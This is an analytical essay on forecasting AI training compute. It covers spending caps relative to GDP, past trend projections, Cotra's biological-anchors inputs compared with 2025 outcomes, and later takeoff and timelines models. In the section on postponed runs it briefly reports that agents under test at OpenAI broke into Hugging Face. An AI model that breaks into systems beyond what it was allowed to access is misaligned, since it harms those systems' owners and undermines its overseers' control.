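Compute can grow quickly for a while if developers keep raising their budgets, but budgets can't outgrow the economy for ever. The time left before spending reaches a cap is:

years left = log(cap / current cost) / log(yearly growth in cost)

If the cap itself grows, the yearly growth in cost has to be divided by the yearly growth in the cap.

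Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, applied this argument to the trend that Amodei and Hernandez had just reported, which he took to be roughly tenfold growth in compute per year. He assumed that the amount of compute a dollar buys rose tenfold every 4 to 12 years. Most of the growth therefore had to come from spending, and he calculated that spending was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

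He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, at about $10 million. If the trend continued from there, a run would cost $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, in five to six years. He assumed that a company could pay about $20 billion, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. The trend would reach that amount in 3.5 to 4.5 years. An unexpected thousandfold improvement in hardware would extend the trend by another three or four years. He concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years.

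The calculation has two small errors. Carey subtracted the hardware growth from the wrong quantity; the cost should rise tenfold every 1.05 to 1.3 years. He also put the Manhattan Project's peak spending at 1% of GDP, citing a source that compared three years of costs with one year's GDP. With 0.4% instead, spending reaches the government limit about half a year sooner. Neither correction changes the conclusion much, because spending that grows almost tenfold a year soon reaches any plausible cap.

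Carey was right that the trend could not last, but it ended long before funding ran out. His projection implied a run of about 10²⁷ FLOP in early 2022, costing around $20 billion. PaLM, from that year, used about 450 times less compute. Carey had warned that his dates were upper bounds. In 2018, Greg Brockman of OpenAI told a congressional committee that he expected the trend to continue for five more years on existing hardware. Carey called this a bold prediction, and it turned out to be wrong.

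Neil Thompson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2020. They called the growth in deep learning's computing demands "economically, technically and environmentally unsustainable" (quoted in *Transformative AI and Compute*) because demand was rising faster than hardware was improving. Growth at the rate of the 2010s is indeed unsustainable, but developers kept raising their budgets for years, from around $1 million for AlphaStar in 2019 to around $500 million for Grok 4 in 2025, an increase of about 2.8 times a year. Such a warning is of limited use to forecasters unless it includes a date.

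In *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Musser (2022) estimated what the largest training run would cost if compute kept doubling every 3.4 months. They used Google's cloud prices, at which a petaFLOPS-day (8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP) cost about $450, and assumed that chips ran at full speed. The largest run would cost over $450 million at the end of 2021 and $13 billion, as much as the search for the Higgs boson, by May 2023. In June 2026 it would cost more than US GDP.

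Cheaper hardware hardly changed the result. The cost would pass US GDP in November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years, and in May 2027 if it doubled every two years. Lohn and Musser mistook Apollo's 2.2% share of federal spending for its share of GDP. This raised their Apollo benchmark from about $80 billion a year to $450 billion, but the trend would have passed the lower figure only about eight months earlier.

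Their second limit was the number of chips. They estimated that data centres received about 35 million AI chips a year. By the end of 2025, the trend would require a single training run to use every chip in every data centre for three years. If the chip count were wrong by a factor of ten, that date would move by only a year.

Lohn and Musser expected the trend to break within two to three years, and suspected that it already had, since GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute the trend implied. They were right about the break but less accurate about what would follow. They advised policymakers to worry less about outspending rivals, because they expected future progress to depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute. Compute in leading language models nevertheless kept growing by about fivefold a year, which is slower than in the 2010s but still fast.

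### Years left from a billion-dollar run

Today's growth is slow enough that the starting point and the cap matter more. The table assumes a training run costing $1 billion at the start of 2027, US GDP of $31 trillion, and GDP growth of 3% a year after inflation.

| Growth in the cost of the largest run | Years to 0.4% of GDP | Years to 1% of GDP | Year it reaches 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times a year | 7.3 | 8.6 | 2035 |
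| 2.4 times a year | 5.7 | 6.8 | 2033 |
| 3 times a year | 4.5 | 5.4 | 2032 |

If the first run costs $2 billion instead, each date is between eight months and about a year earlier. All three dates are at least seven years earlier than in Cotra's projection, in which spending reaches the limit between 2042 and 2043. At the 8.4-year doubling time that Hadshar calculated from the superforecasters' answers, spending would take more than a century to catch up with the limit.

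Once spending reaches the cap, it grows by only 3% a year. If a dollar buys 43% more compute each year, affordable compute takes six years to grow tenfold, compared with about 17 months when it grows fivefold a year.

A developer that raised its spending on one training run from $1 billion to 1% of GDP would spend about 310 times as much, an increase of 2.5 orders of magnitude. On the evenly spread version of Cotra's distribution, this adds about 17 percentage points to the probability that enough compute is affordable. Raising the cap from 0.4% to 1% of GDP accounts for less than three of those points. The forecast therefore depends more on whether spending on one run can keep rising than on the exact share of GDP at which it must stop.

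### Why $725 billion doesn't buy a $725 billion run

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's report on their first-quarter results. That is equivalent to about 2.3% of US GDP, although the companies also build in other countries. The Manhattan Project took a little over a sixth of that share of GDP at its peak.

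None of them could put all of this money into one training run. It pays for land, buildings and power equipment as well as chips, and the companies also use the chips to serve users and cloud customers. Suppose one company invests $200 billion in a year, including $120 billion for AI servers that last four years. Spread over those four years, the servers cost $30 billion a year. A run that uses a quarter of them for four months costs $2.5 billion, or one eightieth of the year's investment.

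A developer can also carry out a large run with almost no capital budget by renting chips. The owner then records the purchase of the chips and the developer records the rent, so adding the two would count the same hardware twice.

Capital spending can't keep growing by 77% a year for long. At that rate, the four companies' spending would reach the railways' 6% of GDP before the end of 2028. Spending on a single run could still grow faster than capital spending after that, because a billion-dollar run is a tiny part of the total. But each increase would then have to take more chips from customers, experiments or other models.

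A single developer's plans are more informative. Tunguz reports that OpenAI plans to spend $295 billion in 2030. This is nearly 1% of current US GDP, but it covers all of the company's spending. If half goes to research and development, as in 2025, and 9.6% of that half goes to final training runs, as in 2024, those runs would cost about $14 billion. At 22.6%, the share at the Chinese developer MiniMax, they would cost about $33 billion.

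Even if one run took all of that money, the cost of the largest run would grow by a factor of 1.9 to 2.4 a year from $1 billion in 2026, which is at or below the historical rate of 2.4. The largest run would then cost about 0.05% to 0.1% of GDP in 2030, far below Cotra's cap. The plan could change, however, and OpenAI might concentrate more of its compute on one run.

### Revenue and borrowing

A developer can pay for larger training runs with revenue, money from selling shares, or loans. Of these, revenue has grown fastest. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* put the revenue of frontier AI companies at about $20 billion a year, growing by a factor of 4.1 each year. If this continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion a year at the end of 2031, close to the world's annual economic output. Every earlier technology industry that grew this fast eventually slowed down,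 so the extrapolation is more reliable for the next two years than for the next six.

Revenue in 2026 exceeded the extrapolation. In August, Reuters cited a source who put Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion at the end of July, and The Business Times reported that OpenAI's had passed $40 billion. Together they exceeded $105 billion, about twice the extrapolated figure for that date. Part of the gap may come from a low starting figure, since OpenAI alone said it had passed $20 billion in 2025.

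At Anthropic's July revenue rate of $65 billion a year, a billion-dollar run costs less than six days of revenue. The run is still expensive because most of that revenue already has other uses. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, compared with revenue of about $16 billion a quarter at the July rate. But the cost of a single run is unlikely to limit a company with this much revenue. If revenue grows 4.1 times a year and the cost of the largest run grows 2.4 times a year, the run's share of revenue falls by four fifths in three years.

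Data centres strain finances more than individual training runs do, because someone has to pay for them before they earn anything. In September, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. If OpenAI can raise money on those terms, equity investors are still willing to fund growth. But share prices depend on expectations, so a disappointing model could close off this source of funding within weeks.

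A credit squeeze would do more damage to the largest training runs by stopping construction than by making compute more expensive. Suppose a company buys $40 billion of hardware that lasts four years and borrows 80% of the price. If the interest rate rises from 6% to 10%, the first year's interest goes up by about $1.3 billion. This raises the combined cost of depreciation and interest by about 11%, which a fast-growing company could absorb. But if lenders would finance only half of the purchase, the company would need to find another $12 billion at once.

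Lenders also care what chips will be worth if the borrower fails. High chip rents in 2026 make old chips better collateral. If rents fell, the collateral would lose value just as the borrower's income dropped. Customers who pay in advance, as IREN's five-year customer did, reduce the builder's need for loans but must raise the cash themselves.

### Budgets that respond to results

Cotra's spending curve rises on a fixed schedule, regardless of whether the last model succeeded. In practice, a developer will probably invest more after a success than after a disappointment.

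Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a training run, earns $10 billion from the model over the next year, and puts a fifth of that revenue into its next run. If this pattern continues, its training budget doubles each year and reaches $4 billion after two years. If revenue then falls to $5 per dollar spent on training, the budget stays at $4 billion, whereas if it rises to $15, the budget triples each year and reaches $36 billion after two more years. A fixed schedule of annual doubling would put the budget at $16 billion in either case.

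Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) includes a limited response of this kind in a larger model of AI progress. In the model, budgets grow at roughly their recent pace until investors and governments recognise what AI could be worth, which he calls "wake-up", and then grow faster. He guessed that wake-up would happen around 2034. The four companies' capital budgets suggest that much of it had happened by 2026, though governments have not yet mobilised resources as they would in a war.

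Davidson's model also includes AI that helps with research on software and chips, so success both raises budgets and makes each dollar more productive. But he doesn't model investors' expected profits, which he has acknowledged is a significant weakness. If AI companies capture little of the value they create, they might be unable to pay for runs much above $5 billion, even after many investors have recognized AI's potential.

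GATE, an economic model that Epoch AI released in 2025, derives investment from its expected benefits. Investing in chips and training reduces what people can consume now but raises what AI can produce later, and the model calculates the best balance between the two. On this approach, spending might rise far above a historical share of GDP, since a large enough return would justify almost any investment. But the calculated optimum is far above what companies invested in 2025. Real investors don't know the returns in advance and can't be sure the returns will go to them rather than to their competitors or customers.

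According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Davidson's model originally gave 2040 for artificial general intelligence, and GATE gives 2034 with its median settings. The two models differ in many inputs besides responsive investment, so the gap between these dates doesn't measure its effect. Running one model twice, once with a fixed spending schedule and once with budgets tied to revenue, would be more useful for forecasting affordable compute.

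Responsive budgets also weaken the exhaustion argument. Carey noted that the trend of the 2010s could continue for more than about a decade only if the economy began to grow tenfold a year, and that extremely powerful AI was the main thing that might make this possible. But such growth can't sustain the trend before that AI exists, because a developer has to pay for the training run that produces it while the economy still grows by about 3% a year.

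### Forecasts for the years after 2027

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives a significant chance that growth in the inputs to AI will soon slow, as companies run into limits on investment, chip production, energy and recruiting. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, expects “appreciable slowing in 2027+”, according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his essays on AI and compute. That is plausible because another two years of growth at 77% would take capital spending past the railways' share of GDP. But if developers moved more of their compute into the largest training run, growth in that run would slow later than growth in total investment.

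In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Parker Whitfill and colleagues estimated how such a slowdown would affect AI capabilities. They started from METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete. In their model, more compute also speeds up algorithmic progress, so this length grows in proportion to compute. Using OpenAI's projection of its compute, they found that models would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability about seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests.

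The proportional relationship is hard to test with past data. Compute and task length both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and any two quantities that grow steadily will appear to move in proportion, whether or not one causes the other. A slowdown in compute would be a much better test. If Whitfill and colleagues are right, a cap on spending does more harm than the spending identity suggests, because it also slows the growth of the algorithmic multiplier.

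In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI examined power, chip production, training data and the delays in moving information between chips, and concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. Power and chip production were the tightest limits. Reaching that size by the end of 2030 from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP requires about threefold growth a year, so even this optimistic forecast is compatible with growth slowing from fivefold a year.

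Epoch mainly asked how much compute developers could physically use, and it is less clear whether one of them would pay for it. If compute per dollar grows by 40% a year from the levels in the previous sections, the run would cost about $40 billion in 2030 at amortised cost, or $110 billion at rental prices. The higher figure is about 0.3% of GDP, close to the Manhattan Project's share at its peak. OpenAI's reported plan leaves between $14 billion and $33 billion for final runs. On these figures, the developer's priorities would limit the run before power or chip production did.

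A forecaster could therefore expect the cost of the largest run to grow by a factor of about 2 to 2.5 a year until 2030, with some chance of a sharp fall in investment and some chance of a much faster rise after a commercial success. If the cost instead kept growing by a factor of 3.5 a year from $1 billion in 2026, it would reach $150 billion in 2030. Cotra's cap allows this, but it would take half of OpenAI's planned spending for that year.

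### Affordable runs that a developer postpones

Even a developer with the money and the chips may decide to wait. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August and paused some other training for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI started the run soon afterwards, so money and hardware were evidently not the obstacle.

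If a developer left 100,000 rented chips idle while waiting two weeks, it would lose about $92 million at $2.74 per chip per hour. It can avoid most of this loss by using the chips for other work, so a short wait costs little compared with the run itself.

Such a hold may not delay the largest run in the world if only one developer waits for a month, because a competitor may overtake it. If a regulator or an agreement made every leading developer wait, the gap between when someone could pay for a run and when someone carried it out would grow by the full length of the delay.

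## How the 2020 forecasts compare with what happened

Cotra's inputs include a price, a budget and a rate of algorithmic progress for 2025, so they can now be compared with the actual figures. The table also gives the superforecasters' medians from the 2022 XPT tournament.

| Input | Cotra, 2020 | Superforecasters, 2022 | Outcome | Source of the outcome | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar, 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 4–8 × 10¹⁷ | Peak speed and rent of an H100 | Good for rented chips |
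| Cost of the largest run, 2025 | $1 billion | $35 million | $500 million amortised, $0.6–1.3 billion rented | Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 4, and H100 rents | Moderate |
| Compute of the largest run, 2025 | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP (implied) | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 | Moderate, since a larger secret run is possible |
| Algorithmic progress | about 1.3 times a year | 1.5 times a year (images only) | about 3 times a year | Epoch AI's estimate for language models | Low, since other estimates run from 1 to 60 |

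Cotra's forecasts of price, budget and total compute for 2025 were all within about a factor of two of the outcome. Her forecast of algorithmic progress was further off, at 1.3x per year compared with an actual 3x per year. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of 65.

### Making the units match

Cotra's price was for a rented chip running at a third of its peak speed, so it should be compared with the price of a rented H100 at the same utilisation. At rents of $1.50 to $3 an hour, the range Epoch AI used for GPT-4.5, a dollar buys between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and Grok 4's training would cost between $630 million and $1.3 billion. Epoch's estimate of about $500 million is an amortised cost. Cotra's budget was therefore about equal to the rental cost and about twice the amortised cost.

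Hadshar reached a different conclusion on price in a personal assessment of the forecasts, first written in early 2023. She extrapolated Epoch AI's figure for the best-value chip, 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, to 6 × 10¹⁸ for 2025, and concluded that Cotra would prove closer than the superforecasters. This holds only if Hadshar used Cotra's 2022 revision, 3.8 × 10¹⁸, because Cotra's original figure is further from Epoch's than the superforecasters' is.

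Epoch's and Cotra's figures are both near 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, but Epoch's is for a gaming card at peak speed, while Cotra's is for chips rented at a discount and run at about 50% utilisation. An H100 cluster at that utilisation yields about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar if the owner writes it off over two years, and 1.6 × 10¹⁸ over four. Cotra's revised figure is therefore two to five times too high for a developer that buys Nvidia's chips. A company that pays only the manufacturing cost of its own chips, as Google does, might come close to it.

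With her original budget, the corrected price implies a largest training run of 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2025, almost eight times Grok 4's compute. Correcting the price makes her forecast of total compute less accurate. At the corrected price, even the $300 million that she considered a conservative budget would have bought twice Grok 4's compute.

The superforecasters' price forecast was good, but their budget forecast was 14 to 36 times too low, depending on how one counts Grok 4's cost. The budget forecast was out of date almost immediately, because OpenAI finished training GPT-4, at an amortised cost of about $40 million, while the tournament was still running. Hadshar gave the superforecasters' long-range spending forecasts little weight for this reason. Her own guess of $650 million for the largest run in 2025, which she called a somewhat arbitrary midpoint between Cotra's conservative and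 central figures, now looks like the best of the three.

### The right level in 2025, at a different growth rate

Cotra's forecast of training compute was roughly right for 2025 because she started too high and then underestimated growth. She expected the largest run to cost $20 million by the end of 2020, which would have bought 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the price she assumed. GPT-3, the best-known large model of that year, used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Her projection then rose 200-fold by 2025, while compute rose nearly 1,700-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4.

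She started above the public record because she thought that proprietary or unreleased models might cost two to eight times as much as the ones outsiders knew about. If a developer secretly spent $20 million on a run in 2020, her growth rate was more accurate than this comparison suggests.

From 2025 onwards, her inputs imply that the largest training run grows 1.9-fold a year, well below the recent rate of three- to fivefold. That gives 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for 2026, a size no known run has reached. Little is published about closed models, so it may take some years to find out whether growth has slowed to her rate. The difference should be obvious by 2030, because she projected 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP for that year and threefold annual growth from Grok 4 would give about 10²⁹.

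### Crox's rerun of Davidson's model

In 2025 John Crox used data from Epoch AI to update Davidson's model of AI takeoff, which had inherited much of Cotra's approach. Astral Codex Ten reports that Cotra and Davidson had assumed effective compute would grow about 3.6 times a year, but that it grows 10.7 times a year in Epoch's data. The Epoch figure combines 3.6-fold yearly growth in physical compute with a 3.0-fold yearly improvement in algorithms.

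Growth of 10.7 times a year compounds to about 140,000-fold over five years, while growth of 3.6 times a year compounds to about 600-fold. On a log scale, algorithms account for around three quarters of the gap between these rates, and longer training runs, which Cotra and Davidson left out, account for most of the rest. The 10.7 figure is partly a projection because the physical growth rate also draws on companies' plans for the next few years.

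Crox's summary gives somewhat different multiples, about 12 for the new data and 2.5 for Davidson's original settings. The difference arises partly because Davidson's growth rates change over time. He capped the share of the world's chips that one developer could use for training, so after 2029 his projected growth in physical compute drops to about 25% a year.

In the updated model, AI that could automate the whole economy arrives around 2030. Alexander attributes this date to putting Epoch's numbers into the model, but Crox also lowered the compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² effective FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms.

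| Settings | Full automation possible |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates only | late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

Crox got the lower requirement by estimating how much AI research the systems of late 2024 could already automate. His central guess was 2.5% of tasks, and he put the effective compute behind those systems at about 10²⁷ FLOP. He kept Davidson's assumption that going from 1% to 100% automation takes a millionfold increase in effective compute. Going from 2.5% to 100% would then take about a 200,000-fold increase, to 2 × 10³² FLOP.

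This estimate is much less certain than the growth rates. Crox called it the more debatable of his changes, and he inferred the size of some systems from the prices their developers charged. One piece of evidence was a METR test on which models from late 2024 scored as well as human researchers when both had about four hours. A good score on a self-contained research problem doesn't show what share of a laboratory's work the model could take over.

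Crox also had to adjust the growth rates. Davidson's model calculates the rate of algorithmic progress from the growth of research effort, rather than taking it as an input. Each doubling of effort produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so to get threefold progress a year, Crox had to make research effort grow by a factor of 2.4 a year (2.4^1.25 is about 3). Developers would find that growth hard to sustain for long.

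He therefore calculated his final scenarios outside the model, with growth slowing over time. In the central one, physical compute grows fourfold a year at first, slowing to 2.5-fold a year by 2030, because data centres would otherwise cost each company hundreds of billions of dollars. That scenario gives a date of 2027 or 2028. The aggressive one gives 2026, the conservative one 2035, and their average is the headline date of 2030.

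### Would one correction have been enough?

In February 2026, Alexander argued that correcting only Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress would have brought her forecast very close to present expectations. The simplified model of her calculation can test this claim because it keeps her required-compute distribution and does not use Crox's lower requirement.

| Growth assumptions | Median date |
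|---|---|
| Cotra's own | about 2050 |
| Algorithms improve threefold a year, within her limits on the total gain | about 2047 |
| Threefold from 2025, without limits | 2036 |
| Threefold from 2020, without limits | 2033 |
| The same, with physical compute growing 3.6-fold a year from Grok 4 | about 2031 |

Changing the rate alone moves the median by only about three years, because algorithms soon reach the maximum gains that Cotra allowed. Alexander's claim holds if one also removes those limits. Removing them is reasonable for a ten-year forecast but harder to defend over longer periods. If algorithms improved threefold every year for 30 years, a system would need 200 trillion times less compute than at the start.

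Counting gains from 2020 onward also slightly overstates progress, because Cotra already allowed researchers two to five years to work out how to use 2020 methods. The last row would require a training run of about 8 × 10²⁹ FLOP, four times the size Epoch AI thought feasible by the end of the decade.

Still, a distribution based on brains and evolution gives a median of about 2031 when combined with the growth rates of the 2020s. This result is the best evidence for Alexander's view that the model's structure was sound.

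### How much credit the method deserves

Alexander's case also rests on two assumptions Cotra made that were far from obvious in 2020. She assumed that AI would keep improving mainly because developers built larger data centres, and that a single measure such as effective compute would track the improvement. Cotra said she had researched algorithmic progress least, and Astral Codex Ten traces her error there mainly to the image-recognition study she started from. Her smaller errors also made her forecast dates later, so they added to this one.

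Alexander grants that the anchors may have been close to the right value by luck. He mainly argues that a forecaster who builds a model from separate inputs, instead of only giving a date, can later find out which input was wrong and replace it.

Critics answer that a model doesn't deserve credit for getting its other parts right if its conclusion is wrong. A reply to Alexander's essay bases this argument on Fermi estimation, which multiplies several rough guesses. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two, in random directions, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of less than five. This works for everyday quantities because people know roughly how large they are. But the errors can't be expected to cancel when one guess might be wrong by a factor of a million, and nobody had the experience to judge whether 10²⁸ or 10³⁸ FLOP was the better guess for a transformative model.

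The reply also gives little weight to the fact that the highest and lowest anchors cancel. An economist who gave a 10% chance to the collapse of all production and 10% to unlimited wealth might still have a sensible median for next year's growth, but readers would wonder how the economist had arrived at the other 80%. On this view, an anchor that adds up the nervous activity of worms over hundreds of millions of years is a sign that the process for choosing anchors was no longer connected to the question.

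Critics also object that some recent progress did not come from increases in the quantity Cotra measured. Since 2024, models have improved a great deal by reasoning longer before they answer, and GPT-5 used far less than 100 times GPT-4's training compute. The critics see this as the kind of change Yudkowsky expected, but Alexander considers it too small to count as a new paradigm. One could count longer reasoning as algorithmic progress, since it gets more capability out of each training FLOP. But if every improvement that doesn't come from physical compute counts as algorithmic progress, then effective compute tracks capabilities partly by definition.

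Some readers suspect that social pressure influenced Cotra's 2020 forecast. They argue that if she had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted another assumption until the date sounded respectable again. Alexander replied that she had almost no freedom in choosing that rate, because there was only one suitable study. His critics pointed out that she changed several other assumptions in 2022, any of which could have been different in 2020. Outsiders cannot settle the question. Cotra wrote in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that she had an incentive to revise too slowly, since a large change would make her earlier judgement look worse, and that most of her social circle pushed her towards earlier dates.

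If current expectations are correct, the critics are right that Cotra's forecast misled anyone who relied on its date. This judgment is conditional because both sides are comparing Cotra's median with other people's forecasts. Yudkowsky's prediction that the date would be earlier than the 2050s looks good by the same standard, though it is easier to predict that a date will be earlier than to predict the date itself.

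Agreement on a date near 2030 is also weak evidence about which input was wrong. The simplified model reaches that date with faster growth and Cotra's original anchors. Kokotajlo has said that he gets a median of about 2030 by replacing only her required-compute distribution. Crox changed both the growth and the compute requirement. Their dates are similar, but their estimates of how much compute is needed differ by several orders of magnitude.

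### What Grok 4 can and can't test

Outsiders can estimate affordable compute after the event, and Cotra's forecast of it did well. The required-compute distribution can't yet be checked this way, because no one has trained a transformative model. Until someone does, the only evidence is a growing list of training runs that were too small or that developers had not yet learned to use well enough.

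Grok 4's training compute of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is equivalent to about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, assuming algorithmic efficiency tripled each year for five years. In the simplified model, Cotra's distribution gives a 10% chance that this is enough for transformative AI, and so a 90% chance of the observed failure to produce it. A rival forecaster who gave it a 1% chance of being enough would have put the probability of that failure at 99%. The absence of transformative AI therefore favours the rival by a ratio of only 99 to 90, which is weak evidence against Cotra's forecast.

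If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, it will pass the middle of Cotra's distribution in about 2031, and the test will become more informative. Several years without transformative AI after that would count heavily against her anchors. If a training run did produce transformative AI, it would show only that the requirement was no higher than that run's compute, since a much smaller run might also have worked.

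### Cotra's revision in 2022

Cotra moved her own median forward by about ten years in 2022, before most of this evidence existed.

| Forecast of transformative AI | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% probability | 2032 | 2026 |
| Probability by 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| 50% probability | about 2050 | 2040 |
| 60% probability | 2064 | 2050 |

Her most important reason was a lower bar for what counts as transformative. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most AI research would be enough. If AI developers would otherwise need ten years to build an automated scientist, a model that does AI research and makes them ten times as fast would shorten that to about a year.

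The lower bar also reduced the amount of training Cotra thought was necessary. She had expected long horizons mainly because a model would need a person's ability to learn unfamiliar skills. A model that writes and tests code for AI research could manage without that ability because its tasks would be similar to its training examples. There is also plenty of code to learn from, and small changes to a program are often quick to test. Cotra therefore gave more weight to the possibility that a scaled-up language model with a horizon of about one second would be enough.

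She mainly changed the required-compute distribution, the input that evidence can't yet test. The price correction was a smaller part of the revision. She didn't replace her trend for algorithmic progress with a faster one, though she expected rising investment and help from AI to speed up research beyond it.

Readers noticed that her new probabilities rose by almost four percentage points a year in the late 2030s but by only one point a year in the 2040s. One explanation in the discussion was that developers can raise their budgets quickly while budgets are small, so each year of the boom covers a wide range of possible requirements. Once a run costs tens of billions of dollars, budgets grow more slowly and each further year covers a smaller range. Others objected that nobody could know the boom would end around 2040, so the yearly increase should fall more gradually.

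### From brains to tasks

Newer forecasts keep the idea of a required amount of effective compute but no longer estimate it from biology. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, originally estimated the requirement from METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. Its target is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading developer would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is more specific than transformative AI and would probably come earlier.

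The calculation starts with the relationship between effective compute and task length in existing models. The forecaster guesses how long a task an automated coder must be able to handle, then extends the relationship to find how much effective compute models would need to reach that length. As in Cotra's forecast, the last step is to compare the compute needed with projected compute to get a date.

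According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, by 2025 the performance of AI systems had become better evidence about the requirement than comparisons with the brain. Extrapolating from performance is still uncertain, because nobody knows whether an automated coder has to complete tasks that take people a month or many years. Longer tasks are also increasingly expensive to build and to test on people, so the measurements may stop when they matter most.

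In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added two other ways to set the requirement, based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift. Uplift is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. A simple version assumes that uplift minus one, the gain over working without AI, doubles at a steady rate:

months left = doubling time in months × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

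Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target uplift of 20. The gain (uplift minus 1) must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The automated coder would then arrive in the spring of 2028.

The current uplift is uncertain. A METR experiment found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, the average answer was 4. With the same target and doubling time, an uplift of 4 gives a date in the autumn of 2027, and 1.04 gives the spring of 2030. The doubling time matters just as much. It comes partly from the same staff surveys, and participants may overestimate how much AI helps them.

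Kokotajlo was struck that the methods based on task length, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date. This agreement is less impressive than it would be from three independent methods, because the same people chose the inputs for each and all three use the same projection of effective compute. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results beforehand.

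### What compute forecasts still do

The simple uplift formula has no term for compute. Using it means assuming that whatever has driven recent progress will continue at the same pace. The full AI Futures model does include compute, partly so that it can represent a slowdown in spending or chip production.

Those assumptions noticeably affect the dates. When the group rebuilt its model in 2025, lower projections for the growth of compute and research staff delayed its coding milestone by about a year, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. Allowing for the compute that researchers need for experiments delayed it by roughly another year. In Cotra's version, experiments affected the budget but not how fast algorithms improved. In the newer model, a developer that runs short of chips improves its algorithms more slowly, even if AI writes all its code.

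Simpler extrapolations also depend on compute. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extrapolates a 170-day doubling time for task length and estimates that models would be able to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. One reason it gives for caution is that growth in compute will probably begin to slow near the end of that period.

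The idea that the size of one training run determines what a model can do has weakened. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls it "increasingly fraught" and now reports progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. In the update's model, the index still depends on effective compute, with every tenfold increase adding the same number of points, and revenue grows about tenfold for every 15 points.

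The August version also explicitly simulates the training run of the leading model. Better algorithms no longer improve a model immediately, because the developer has to spend time and compute retraining it. This change makes the fastest scenarios less likely and lets the forecasters estimate how much a policy that restricts compute would delay each milestone. Their published dates assume no such policy and apply only if AI development goes as fast as technically feasible.
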